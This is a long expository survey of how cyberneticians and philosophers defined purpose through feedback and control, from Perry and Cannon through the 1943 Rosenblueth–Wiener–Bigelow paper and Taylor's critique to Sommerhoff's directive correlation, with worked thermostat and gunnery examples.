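# Cybernetic Accounts of Purpose: Feedback, Adaptation and Control as Definitions of Goal-Directed Machines

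## Purpose before cybernetics, and how a feedback loop works

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, after the Greek word for a steersman. One of its early aims was to define purpose. When people say that a hawk is after a mouse or a torpedo is homing on a ship, they describe a process by something it has not yet reached. From the 1940s to the 1960s, engineers, physiologists and philosophers tried to explain in purely mechanical terms what makes such descriptions true.

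Teleology is the explanation of a thing or event by the purpose it serves. "Goal-directed" describes behaviour or systems that people say pursue a goal, without assuming any particular account of goals. On most accounts from this period, whether a system is goal-directed must depend on its present organisation or behaviour, not on its history or its designer's intentions. Philosophers came to call these system-property accounts. Critics have objected from the start that a definition broad enough to include a hawk tends also to include a thermostat, and perhaps a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

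### Why purpose was suspect

The old name for an end that explains what leads up to it is a final cause. In Aristotle's biology, the grown bird is the end of what happens in the egg. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts reviewed this history in the 1940s in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, their summary of a conference on the mechanics of purpose. In their account, Thomas Aquinas built Aristotle's ends into a hierarchy of values rising to God, and by separating the divine cause from natural causes he left Christians free to investigate physics.

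That left a problem about time. A hawk dives before it catches the mouse, so if the catch explains the dive, a later event seems to cause an earlier one. If the mouse escapes, the cause seems to be an event that never happens. McCulloch and Pitts thought Aristotle had not claimed this. They compared his ends to potential energy, which physicists use in calculations without supposing that it pushes anything. Suspicion of teleology persisted, however. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts that Lawrence K. Frank, a social scientist close to the early cyberneticians, wrote in 1948 that science had progressed by rejecting teleology as a supernatural idea. Frank added that the strictly mechanistic outlook had drawn biologists and psychologists away from the organisms they wanted to understand.

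In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry argued that purpose is not just causation read backwards. That idea might seem plausible because, given a law and the present state of things, one can calculate the past as well as the future, so perhaps physics has no direction in time either. But a body that falls from rest has the velocity *v = gt*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time since it began to fall. Perry points out that its velocity at any moment depends on how long it has already fallen, not on whether it falls any further. Nor does a process have a purpose just because it tends towards an end state. Energy tends to disperse until it can do no more work, yet nobody thinks that each exchange of energy takes place for the sake of the dispersal. Perry argued that an event happens for the sake of an outcome only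 if the prospect of that outcome helps to decide whether the event happens.

Psychologists had a further reason to avoid explaining behaviour by aims. John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism in 1913, wanted a science of stimulus and response that made no appeal to private experience, and an animal's aims seemed to be part of that experience. He defined responses as "muscle contractions and gland secretions". But Tolman (1922), in *A New Formula for Behaviorism*, noted Watson's own claim that a student who knew nothing of glands or smooth muscle could produce an accurate study of the emotions. If so, Tolman argued, studying behaviour must be different from studying muscles.

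### Tolman, Cannon and Perry

Edward Tolman, who began running rats through mazes at Berkeley soon after he arrived in 1918, thought that a behaviourist could keep the word "purpose". In *Instinct and Purpose* he wrote that he was interested in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels". In the autobiographical sketch that Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964) reprints, he dismisses Watson's approach as "muscle-twitchism". For Tolman a response is a change that the animal brings about in its situation, whichever muscles it uses. He took his two marks of purpose, persistence and docility (in the old sense of teachability), from Perry. His example is the cat that Edward Thorndike shut in a box. The cat keeps trying one thing after another until it gets out, and over repeated trials it learns what works. Tolman held that nobody can describe this behaviour without mentioning getting out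 of the box, and that mentioning it does not imply a cause in the future. He built a whole psychology on that basis in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). According to Nahas, his student Zing-Yang Kuo had objected that Tolman inferred purposes from behaviour rather than observing them, and by 1928 Tolman had agreed, while insisting that the inference was still objective.

Walter Cannon, who headed physiology at Harvard Medical School, coined the word homeostasis in 1926 for the steady conditions that an organism maintains inside itself by coordinated reactions. He chose "homeo", from the Greek for *similar*, because the conditions vary within limits. His main illustration, which Bechtel and Bich (2024) describe in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, was blood sugar. The normal range is 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above it, some of the sugar soaks into loose tissue under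 the skin and around the muscles, while the liver and muscles convert some into a storage form, glycogen. Below it, glycogen turns back into sugar. Serious symptoms appear only at around 45, and sugar overflows into the kidney only above 180. Bechtel and Bich argue that the cyberneticians later narrowed this idea to holding a fixed value by negative feedback. The blood-sugar case supports them, because sugar soaks into tissue when it is plentiful and seeps back when it is scarce without any mechanism comparing its level with a target. Cannon still influenced cybernetics through Arturo Rosenblueth, who worked with him at Harvard for more than a decade and co-wrote the 1943 paper that defined purposeful behaviour by negative feedback.

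Cannon dedicated *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) to Perry, who appears in the French edition, *La sagesse du corps* (2024), as "guide, philosophe et ami". Perry had already asked in 1917 whether a thermostat has a purpose. His paper that year describes what he called complementary adjustment. Something in the surroundings, which varies independently of the organism, pushes the organism away from its normal state, and the organism uses its own store of energy to cancel the push. Perry wrote this as *E + R = C*, meaning that the action of the environment plus the response gives a constant result. A candle flame does not qualify, because it recovers its shape after a gust of wind only when the gust has stopped, and does nothing to oppose it. Perry thought that the governor of a steam engine and the thermostat do qualify, and that it was irrelevant that people had designed them, since such a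 mechanism might equally have arisen in nature.

Perry still declined to call them purposive, though he allowed that doing so would not be nonsense. In *E + R = C* the response depends on the stimulus according to a fixed rule. The response produces a constant result, but nothing in the rule makes it occur *because* it produces that result. A thermostat wired backwards, for example, goes on heating a hot room, and no part of it changes as a result. Perry kept "purpose" for adjustment that experience can modify, as when an animal drops the movements that fail and keeps the one that succeeds. The psychologist Howard Warren, writing at about the same time, applied a less strict standard. He took the governor as evidence that a mechanical process could be purposive without any vital spirit inside the regulator, provided the process was anticipatory.

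### The parts of a feedback loop

These writers had in mind James Watt's governor of 1788. Early steam engines sped up or slowed down whenever the boiler pressure or the load changed. Watt hung a pair of metal balls from a vertical shaft that turned with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows, gravity pulls the balls in and the valve opens. In his chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*, Gary Cziko traces the principle back to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, with a float that worked much like the one in a modern toilet tank.

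All these devices contain a feedback loop, in which a system's output affects its later input. The same parts appear in each.

| Part | Watt's governor | Heater with a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: measures the quantity in question | the spinning balls | the thermometer |
| Reference value (or set point): the value the system works to keep | the speed for which the engineer has set the linkage | the setting on the dial |
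| Error: the reference value minus the sensed value | how far the balls sit from their position at that speed | the dial setting minus the reading |
| Output: what the system does about the error | steam let into the engine | heat from the furnace |
| Environment: what the output acts on | the engine and the machinery it drives | the room |
| Disturbance: an outside influence that would move the quantity if the system did nothing | a heavier load, a fall in boiler pressure | a cold night, an open window |

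The parts of a feedback loop need not be separate objects. In the governor, the balls and linkage do both the sensing and the comparing. In animals, the reference value can be even harder to find. Bechtel and Bich describe a long dispute over body temperature, in which H. T. Hammel treated a region of the brain as something like a thermostat, while Andrej Romanovsky denies that this region compares the temperature with any set value.

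This arrangement answers the old worry that purpose requires the future to cause the present. The furnace burns because the room is now colder than the dial setting. The setting is a present fact about the device, and it plays the causal role that the future warm room appeared to play. Each cause comes before its effect, but the chain runs in a circle, from furnace to room to thermometer and back to the furnace.

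Feedback is negative when a difference from the goal value causes action that reduces the difference, and positive when the action increases it. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, positive feedback amplifies a faint hum again and again until it becomes a howl. Cziko notes that a toilet tank with positive feedback would add water when it already had too much.

Negative feedback controllers also differ in how they correct errors. A simple household thermostat is an on/off controller. It runs the furnace at full power below one temperature and stops it at a slightly higher one, so the room drifts up and down between the two. Watt's governor uses proportional control, in which the correction grows with the error. Proportional control is easier to analyse, and a single calculation shows most of its important properties.

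### A room in numbers

Take a room that would sit at the outdoor temperature if nobody heated it. The dial says 20°, and the heater warms the room by 9 degrees for every degree of error. If *T* is the temperature of the room, the heating effect in degrees is 9 × (20 − *T*). When it is 0° outside, the room settles where

*T* = 0 + 9 × (20 − *T*).

Collecting the terms gives 10*T* = 180, so *T* = 18°. The error is then 2 degrees, which produces the 18 degrees of heating needed to keep the room at 18°. When it is 10° outside, 10*T* = 190 and the room settles at 19°, so a 10-degree change in the weather changes the room's temperature by one degree.

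To get the general rule, write *R* for the reference value, *D* for the temperature the room would have without the heater, and *G* for the loop gain, which says how strongly the loop responds to a given error. Here *G* is 9. The room settles where

*T* = *D* + *G*(*R* − *T*), and therefore *T* = (*D* + *GR*) / (1 + *G*).

If *D* changes and stays changed, the loop reduces the resulting change in *T* to the change in *D* divided by 1 + *G*. With a gain *G* of 99, the same room would settle at 19.8° in freezing weather and at 19.9° on the milder day.

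The room never quite reaches 20°, because at 20° the error would be zero, the heater would give no heat, and the room would cool. Perry's description of the response as "equal in quantity and opposite in sign" to the disturbance is not quite true of a plain proportional device, because the correction always falls a little short. The remaining error keeps the correction going. Engineers can remove it by making the output build up for as long as any error remains.

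The formula also explains a design for telephone amplifiers. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Laboratories needed amplifiers that could lie on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years while their vacuum tubes wore out. He built them with far more amplification than the job required and gave up most of it to negative feedback. When a loop's gain is high, losing much of it barely changes the result. If the gain of the room's heater falls by about half, from 99 to 49, the room in freezing weather drops only from 19.8° to 19.6°.

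### Overshoot and oscillation

On these figures more gain always looks better. What limits it is delay. Consider a loop that works in steps, measuring its error each time and correcting a fraction *k* of it. After one step the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. Start with an error of 8 degrees:

| *k* | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 … | settles |
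| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 … | overshoots each time, then settles |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 … | swings ever wider |

The loop settles for any *k* between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the error alternates between 8 and −8 forever. If *k* is negative, the feedback is positive, and the error grows without changing sign.

Suppose the room heater, with its gain of 9, now reads the thermometer only once an hour, and the room responds fully before the next reading. The balance point in freezing weather is still 18°. But if the room starts at 17.9°, the next three readings are 18.9°, 9.9° and 90.9°. In the table's terms, this loop has a *k* of 10. The heater held the room steady when it could respond continuously, but now it makes the temperature swing more and more widely, because it keeps correcting for a temperature the room has already left.

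McCulloch and Pitts put the limit at a gain of one, where gain is the share of a disturbance that comes back after one trip round the loop. Above that, the swings grow until they destroy the system, or until they are so large that the gain falls to one and they continue at that size. They say the characteristic disease of negative feedbacks is that "they cease to be negative". The limit is too strict as a rule for every kind of disturbance, since a heater that responds continuously can handle a slow change in the weather with a gain of 9. It holds for disturbances that alternate so quickly that the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way. McCulloch and Pitts note that the gain varies with frequency. The on/off thermostat is a harmless case of swings that stop growing. It switches the furnace fully on or off in response to a tiny error, so the temperature never settles,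 but the furnace has limited power and the temperature varies by only a degree or so.

Damping is whatever makes the swings die away. Friction in a governor's linkage supplies some. Lowering the gain also adds damping, but it leaves a larger error. A controller can also add damping by reducing its correction as the error shrinks. James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors set out the mathematics that distinguishes a governor whose swings die away from one whose swings grow.

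## Purpose as negative feedback: the 1943 definition

By the start of the Second World War, aeroplanes flew so fast that the established methods of aiming anti-aircraft guns no longer worked. A shell takes several seconds to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be by then. Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the war working on a machine to predict that position. Their work led to a seven-page paper whose definition of purpose became the classic one in cybernetics.

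### The anti-aircraft predictor

The simplest prediction extends the plane's present course in a straight line. If the plane flies at 150 metres a second and the shell needs ten seconds, the gunner aims 1,500 metres ahead of the plane. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, grants that this is a reasonable guess, because a plane that doubles back and curves takes longer to do its job and stays in danger longer. But once the first shell bursts, the pilot will probably swerve.

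Wiener saw that real pilots are easier to hit than they would be if they could swerve at will and bluff like good poker players. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out and may break up the plane. Moving the controls directly changes only the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its velocity and more time to change its position. A plane that accelerates sideways at 2 metres per second squared, for example, is 1 metre off its original line after one second, 4 metres off after two and 100 metres off after ten. Pilots under fire also tend to fall back on the manoeuvres they learned in training.

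A plane's recent path gives some information about where it will be in the next few seconds, and Wiener treated prediction as a mathematical operation on the past of a curve. No machine can carry out the perfect operation, but engineers can build machines that approximate it. Samuel Caldwell of MIT suggested trying such operations on the differential analyser, a computing machine that Vannevar Bush had developed there, and Wiener then worked with Bigelow on a war project. The project achieved little as a weapon, and Pickering calls it unsuccessful in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but he credits it with turning Wiener's attention to purposeful behaviour.

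Wiener and Bigelow had to include people in their calculation, because a pilot flew the plane and, in most systems, a human gun-pointer tracked it. They therefore needed a mathematical description of how someone follows a moving thing. They concluded that feedback is extremely important in voluntary action. Their engineering model was the steering engine of a ship. The difference between the position of the wheel and the position of the tiller opens steam valves, and the steam moves the tiller until the difference disappears. If something holds the tiller back, the valves let in more steam, so the rudder reaches the right angle almost regardless of the load.

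Wiener applied the same description to picking up a pencil. People do not choose which muscles to contract. They decide to pick up the pencil, and the amount by which it is not yet picked up then shrinks at every stage. This requires the nervous system to receive information about the remaining gap, either from the eyes or from the sense of where the limbs are. Syphilis of the spinal cord can destroy this sense of limb position, and patients who have lost it cannot pick up the pencil without using their eyes or some other substitute.

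### The tremor of cerebellar patients

Too much feedback should spoil a movement in a different way from too little. Wiener and Bigelow took this idea to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Cannon's colleague at Harvard, and asked whether any patients overshoot when they try to pick something up, then swing back and forth out of control. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. The three wrote up their view together.

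In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots when the light moves, the light pulls it more strongly the other way. If it then overshoots by more, the swings grow until the machine misses the light altogether. This happens when a feedback loop has too little damping. They compare the machine to a cerebellar patient who looks normal at rest, but whose hand shakes more and more as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, until the water spills. Based on this similarity, they suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

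Wiener later called the tremor a "most significant confirmation" of the hypothesis. It is suggestive evidence, since he and Bigelow had used engineering to predict what such a disorder should look like before they knew it existed. But Rosenblueth and colleagues give no measurements of the delay or the gain in a patient's arm, and two systems can oscillate in similar ways for different reasons. The tremor is also better evidence about how people carry out their purposes than about what a purpose is, since the patient is still trying to drink even though the feedback has stopped being negative at the frequency of the tremor.

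### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by proposing to study any object, living or not, through its output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and its input (any outside event that changes the object). They leave out its internal structure. They call this approach behaviouristic and contrast it with functional study, which concerns how the object works inside. They define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so they narrow it by four successive divisions.

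The first distinction, between active and passive behaviour, is about energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy for its output. It may have stored that energy earlier, and an input may trigger the output, but the input does not power it. All other behaviour is passive.

Active behaviour is purposeful if someone can interpret it as aimed at a goal, and purposeless otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Roughly, the torpedo reaches the ship's position while the ship is there.

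"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour "teleological" if it uses feedback, meaning that signals from the goal modify the object's activity while it is going on. Engineers also used "feedback" for any return of output energy to the input, including positive feedback in some amplifiers. The paper restricts the term to control by the margin of error between the object's present state and its goal.

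Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. A predictive object responds to where its target will be. The order of prediction depends on how many paths the object must foresee. The paper applies these divisions to several examples.

| Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown object, soaring bird | passive | the thrower supplies the energy, or it stays in the air outside the bird |
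| Roulette wheel | purposeless | its makers designed it to favour no result |
| Clock | purposeless | it runs in an orderly way, but towards no particular final condition |
| Gun | purposeless | people use it for their purposes, but it can equally well fire at random |
| Target-seeking torpedo | purposeful, with feedback | reaching the target is part of how it works |
| Snake striking at a frog | purposeful, without feedback | the strike is too fast for new signals from the eye to correct it |
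| Amoeba following a source | feedback, not predictive | it follows the source without anticipating its path |
| Bloodhound on a trail | feedback, not predictive | smell gives it information about place but not about time |
| Cat chasing a mouse | feedback, first-order prediction | it runs towards the mouse's future position |
| Person throwing a stone at a moving target | second-order prediction | the thrower must foresee the paths of the target and the stone |

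Shooting with a sling or a bow calls for still higher orders of prediction. By this count an anti-aircraft predictor needs at least the second order, since it must allow for both the plane and the shell. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought, without offering an experiment, that the nervous system of a rat or dog probably could not manage the third or fourth order but that a human's perhaps could, and that this might explain some of the gap between people and other mammals.

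The clock and the gun are counterexamples to the earlier claim that all machines are purposeful. Every machine serves somebody's purpose, but reaching a goal plays no part in how most machines work. The same classes of behavior apply to animals, although animals and machines differ greatly inside. Organisms consist mainly of proteins and other soft materials, while machines are mostly metal, and a television receiver scans a picture point by point, while the human eye uses about 120 million receptors at once. These differences belong to the study of function rather than behavior. Only another cat would be a perfect model of a cat, but an engineer who wanted a robot that behaved roughly like an animal would use metal parts and vacuum tubes.

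### Interpretation, fact and the snake

The definition of purpose as what "may be interpreted" as aimed at a goal does not fit well with what Rosenblueth and colleagues say about voluntary acts. They saw that the definition was vague, and replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact", not a matter of interpretation. When people lift a glass of water, they select a purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. On this view, physiologists who stimulate the motor region of the brain do not produce a voluntary movement, because they activate the outgoing pathways without activating a purpose.

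This argument relies on what happens inside a person, which the behaviouristic method had set aside. It also applies only to creatures that act voluntarily. A torpedo cannot select a purpose, so extending the argument to it depends on somebody judging that its behaviour resembles a person's. The two claims could be reconciled by saying that human purposes are facts and that observers extend the word to other things that behave similarly, but the torpedo would then be purposeful only by extension, whereas the paper calls it "intrinsically purposeful". Rosenblueth and his co-authors conceded that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "operationally largely meaningless" and kept the concept because they found it useful. Their narrower term, teleological behaviour, is the precise one, and they define it by error correction.

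The other difficulty is how the paper classifies a snake's strike. It states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", since some signals from the goal must direct it at some time, but then lists the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas thinks the meaning of "feedback" has shifted, so that a signal from the goal is enough to start any purposeful act, but only teleological acts use such signals throughout.

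That reading helps with the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. But the frog's position before the strike is not an error in anything the snake has done yet, so calling it negative feedback stretches the paper's definition. The reading does not help with the other example in the same class, a machine that someone sets to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light. This machine never gets a signal from the lamp that it can use. Any aim it has comes from the person who set it up, as with a gun that someone has aimed at a lamp. If the gun has no purpose of its own, it is hard to see why the machine should have one. The cleanest repair is to drop the class without feedback. The definition then holds, but it no longer covers the snake's strike or any other aimed movement that is too quick to correct.

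The paper's position on causes is also unclear. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, Cziko presents the paper as explaining purpose by present causes that act in a circle. Rosenblueth and colleagues reject causes that come after their effects and insist that teleology is compatible with determinism. But they also write that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality", and they never describe a circle of causes. Nahas finds this odd and suggests that they meant to assign causes to functional study and purposes to behaviouristic study, so that asking whether a purpose causes anything confuses two ways of looking at an object. On that reading, the paper defines which behaviour counts as teleological and leaves engineers and physiologists to find out how each object produces it.

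### Richard Taylor's objections

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed a three-part exchange about the 1943 paper. Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, wrote the opening critique. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper, and Taylor answered them in a rejoinder.

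Some objections concern the wording. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, notes that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. This is true, but it barely weakens the 1943 scheme. A rock in a stream supplies no energy, so the scheme classes its behaviour as passive, and the question of whether it has a purpose does not arise.

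The reply weakened that defence. Nahas says that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their classification in 1950 to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. The revision is understandable, since a needle swinging to the north looks at least as goal-directed as a snake's strike. But the earth's magnetic field supplies the energy that turns the needle, and the pull back towards north grows stronger as the needle is turned away from it, up to a quarter turn. If that counts as purpose, it is hard to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

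Taylor also objected to "correlation", which the 1943 paper uses only once and never defines. In ordinary use, Taylor says, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so almost any process ends in a correlation with something. Even a broken clock reaches a final condition, with its hands in a definite position at a definite time. The Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi uses such a case to reconstruct the cyberneticians' position in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), a study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal". On this reconstruction, a wall clock that has stopped at eleven did not have eleven o'clock as its goal, because that position plays no part in explaining how the clock ran. A final state is a goal only if it belongs to the organisation of the behaviour.

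This is a good answer, but it seems to conflict with another part of the reply. Nahas quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener as requiring that purpose be recognisable "from the nature of the act", not from the structure of the thing that acts. An observer who may not look inside the clock can still tell that eleven o'clock was an accident by interfering and seeing what changes. If someone moves the target ship after launch, a homing torpedo changes course, whereas nothing that happens to the clock will make it head for eleven again. This test uses only inputs and outputs, so it meets Taylor's objection on the paper's own terms. However, it detects the correction of error and doesn't use the vague general definition of purpose.

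Taylor also restated negative feedback, as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object "to oppose whatever it is doing". This wording leaves out the goal. Friction opposes whatever a sliding box is doing, but the box has no error to correct. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had tied feedback to a margin of error measured from a goal, so an objection that depends on Taylor's wording does not apply to their definition.

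### Whose goal is it?

More seriously, Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of a lifeless object without quietly bringing in the purposes of a person. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls drove the car instead of a human being, and they plainly expected the answer to be none. Rózsahegyi reports that they also held the intentions of a machine's designer to be irrelevant. In their view, the goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit.

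They were right that pointing to the designer does not settle the matter. A hunting rifle also serves human purposes, but Rózsahegyi observes that its target has no influence on how it works, whereas a homing torpedo's whole operation changes when a target appears. That difference is in the machines and does not depend on who built them.

But the examples in the reply do not fit the 1943 definition. The definition treats a goal as a final condition, while in the examples it is a thing, such as a rabbit or a source of sound. Rózsahegyi takes up a difficulty raised by the American philosopher Israel Scheffler. The final condition cannot send the signals that guide the behaviour, because it does not exist until the behaviour is over. The rabbit can send signals, but it is not a final condition. Treating the goal as an object also causes problems when the object does not exist, and it fails to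 distinguish machines that do opposite things. Rosenblueth and Wiener mention that a light-sensitive mechanism may have the goal of seeking light or of avoiding it. Both mechanisms respond to the same lamp, so the lamp cannot explain the difference between their goals.

The parts of a feedback loop suggest a solution. The lamp supplies the sensor's signal, and part of the mechanism sets the value the signal should have. For a simple light-seeker, that value might be equal light on its left and right sensors, with wiring that turns it towards the brighter side. A light-avoider has the reverse wiring. Each machine then has its goal at the start, before the final condition exists. Someone who refuses on principle to look inside the machine cannot give this answer, although an observer might infer the wiring from enough trials. Rózsahegyi adds that people built the wiring, so in her view a full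 explanation of the machine's goal leads back to human activity.

### Belief and desire

Rosenblueth and Wiener had criticised Taylor for attacking their idea of purpose without offering his own. In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted this as fair, though he denied that the omission had weakened his criticisms, and gave his own definition. He called behaviour purposeful if the agent desires some future state of affairs and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. He added that the belief and the desire might be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, one can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair.

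Taylor took the idea from the philosopher Curt Ducasse, who had written on the subject in the 1920s. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, Ducasse held that an act is purposive when the agent performs it because they desire a certain result and believe the act will produce it. A tank that refills itself with a ball float has no purpose on this account, because it has no beliefs or desires. Taylor also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since Perry had discussed practically the same one in 1917. Perry had declined to call the thermostat and the governor purposive, which supports Taylor's case.

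Suppose one driver of the car means to run the man down and another means only to frighten him and swerve at the last moment. Until the swerve, their driving may be identical. For Taylor, their purposes differ all along, and the drivers know their own purposes without watching how they drive. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have to wait for the swerve, or arrange further tests, to tell the purposes apart. This is awkward for their account because their own paper had traced the concept of purpose to people's awareness of their voluntary acts, and an outside observer of inputs and outputs does not have that kind of knowledge.

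Taylor's account also has a weak point. If a man's confidence in his chair counts as a belief, Taylor needs to explain why a torpedo does not tacitly believe that turning left will bring it closer to the ship. If the only evidence for the man's belief is that he sat down, the evidence for the torpedo's is of the same kind. Taylor could reply that people have conscious beliefs and desires, and that their tacit ones are similar in nature. That may well be right, but it excludes machines because of what they are rather than what they do, so it would not persuade someone who thinks that purpose is a pattern in behaviour. In a short note in the same journal, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Moulyn (1951) complained that the whole discussion had overlooked the psychological side of the problem.

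On balance, Rosenblueth and Wiener could defend the claim that self-correcting machines form a real class, whose members behave differently from guns and clocks regardless of what anyone thinks about them. They did not show that belonging to this class is what people mean by purpose, and their 1950 revision made the boundary of the class less clear.

### Wiener's *Cybernetics*

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener explained what travels round a feedback loop. The 1943 paper had referred to "signals from the goal" without explaining what a signal was. He did not sharpen the definition of purpose, and the book's index lists the word only in connection with purpose tremor. While working on the predictor, Wiener and Bigelow had come to think that control engineering and communication engineering were inseparable, because both deal with messages. They understood a message as a sequence of measurable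 events spread out in time, whether carried by electricity, a mechanical linkage or a nerve. The track of an aeroplane and a series of thermometer readings are both messages in this sense.

This let the same mathematics cover both prediction and control. Prediction is an operation on the past of a message, and a controller acts on a message about its own error. Pickering says the book extended the 1943 account to the flow and processing of information that devices like the predictor depend on, and so brought in digital computing, information theory, psychology and psychiatry.

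The book also changed the place of the nervous system in the account. Wiener argued that some of the nervous system's most characteristic activities make sense only as circular processes, which pass out through the muscles and come back in through the sense organs. Physiologists had tended to treat it as a self-contained organ that receives inputs from the senses and sends outputs to the muscles. When someone picks up a pencil, the loop runs partly through the hand and the pencil, so examining the brain alone could not reveal all of it. This account is much more definite about causes than the 1943 paper was.

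The French philosopher Henri Bergson had contrasted the reversible time of Newton's physics with the one-way time in which living things grow and remember. Wiener, as quoted by Nahas, placed modern automata in Bergson's kind of time alongside living things. A machine that receives messages and acts on them later has a past that affects what it does next, so the direction of time could no longer separate organisms from machines.

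In his preface to the second edition of 1961, Wiener described the anti-aircraft predictor as an early step towards machines that learn. Choosing the best settings for a predictor requires long experience with the statistics of the paths it has to predict. An engineer can work out the settings in advance, but a machine could also gather the statistics and adjust its own settings. Wiener compared this with a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces according to the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel. Perry had refused to call the thermostat purposive because nothing in it changes when it fails, an objection that doesn't apply to a machine that adjusts itself in this way.

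## Purpose as matched variation: Sommerhoff's directive correlation

A snake's strike is over before the snake can correct it, so a definition of purpose based on error correction has trouble including it. Biologists say that a hare's white coat is adapted to snow, that a strike is directed at a frog and that shivering is a response to cold, yet only the shivering clearly involves a feedback loop. Adaptedness is also not a quantity that physics measures. In *Analytical biology*, Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) set out to give words like "adapted" and "directed" an exact physical meaning without assuming any particular mechanism. He looked for that meaning in a relation between events, which he called directive correlation.

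### The definition

The relation involves four things at three moments. At *t₀* there is a condition that influences the other three. Sommerhoff called it the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common". At a later moment, *t₁*, there is an action and the circumstances it has to suit. At *t₂* there is an outcome that depends on both. When a snake strikes at a frog, the coenetic variable is the frog's position when the snake sees it. The action is the direction of the strike, the circumstances are the frog's position during the strike, and the outcome is the frog in the snake's mouth.

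Sommerhoff draws this as a diamond lying on its side, with time running from left to right. Arrows lead from the coenetic variable at the left corner to the action and the circumstances, and from each of those to the outcome at the right corner.

The action and the circumstances are directively correlated, with respect to that outcome, if the coenetic variable could have taken a range of other values, and each would have changed both the action and the circumstances in matching ways, so that the outcome still followed. The definition therefore depends on what would have happened had the coenetic variable been different. A snake that always struck straight ahead would catch any frog sitting there, but its strike would not have changed if the frog had sat to the left, so the strike and the frog's position are not directively correlated.

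Write *c* for the coenetic variable, *a* for the action and *e* for the circumstances. Both *a* and *e* depend on *c*, and a function *f* expresses what it takes for them to match. The condition is that

*f*(*a*, *e*) = 0 for every value of *c* in the range.

In Sommerhoff's 1969 version, which Stern (2020) quotes in *A Sharper Image*, this equation is a necessary condition for the goal but need not be a sufficient one. A well-aimed shot therefore counts as directed even if the shell is a dud.

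The simplest case is a searchlight that follows an aircraft. If *a* is the direction of the beam and *e* the direction of the aircraft, then *f* is *a* − *e*. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used this example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to show that regulation doesn't mean immobility. The searchlight swings through a wide range of angles while the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero.

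### A gun and three speeds

A gun has to aim ahead of its target, which makes the matching less obvious. Suppose an aeroplane flies in a straight line in front of a gun at a constant speed of 100, 150 or 200 metres a second, and passes a marker at *t₀*. An instrument measures the speed at the marker and turns the gun. The gun fires five seconds later, at *t₁*, and the shell reaches the line of flight at *t₂*, ten seconds after the plane passed the marker. For simplicity, the shell takes five seconds wherever on the line the gun is aimed. Distances in the table are in metres past the marker.

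| Speed at *t₀* | Plane at *t₁* (*e*) | Point of aim (*a*) | Plane at *t₂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 150 m/s | 750 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 200 m/s | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The plane's speed is the coenetic variable because it affects both where the plane is when the gun fires and, through the instrument, where the gun points. The shell hits if the point of aim is twice as far along as the plane is at *t₁*, so *f*(*a*, *e*) = *a* − 2*e*, which is zero in every row.

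A gun bolted in place and aimed at the 1,500-metre point would also hit a plane flying at 150 metres a second, behaving exactly as the first gun does. But at either of the other speeds it would miss by 500 metres, because its aim does not vary with the plane's position. Its aim and the plane's position are therefore not directively correlated, even when the gun hits.

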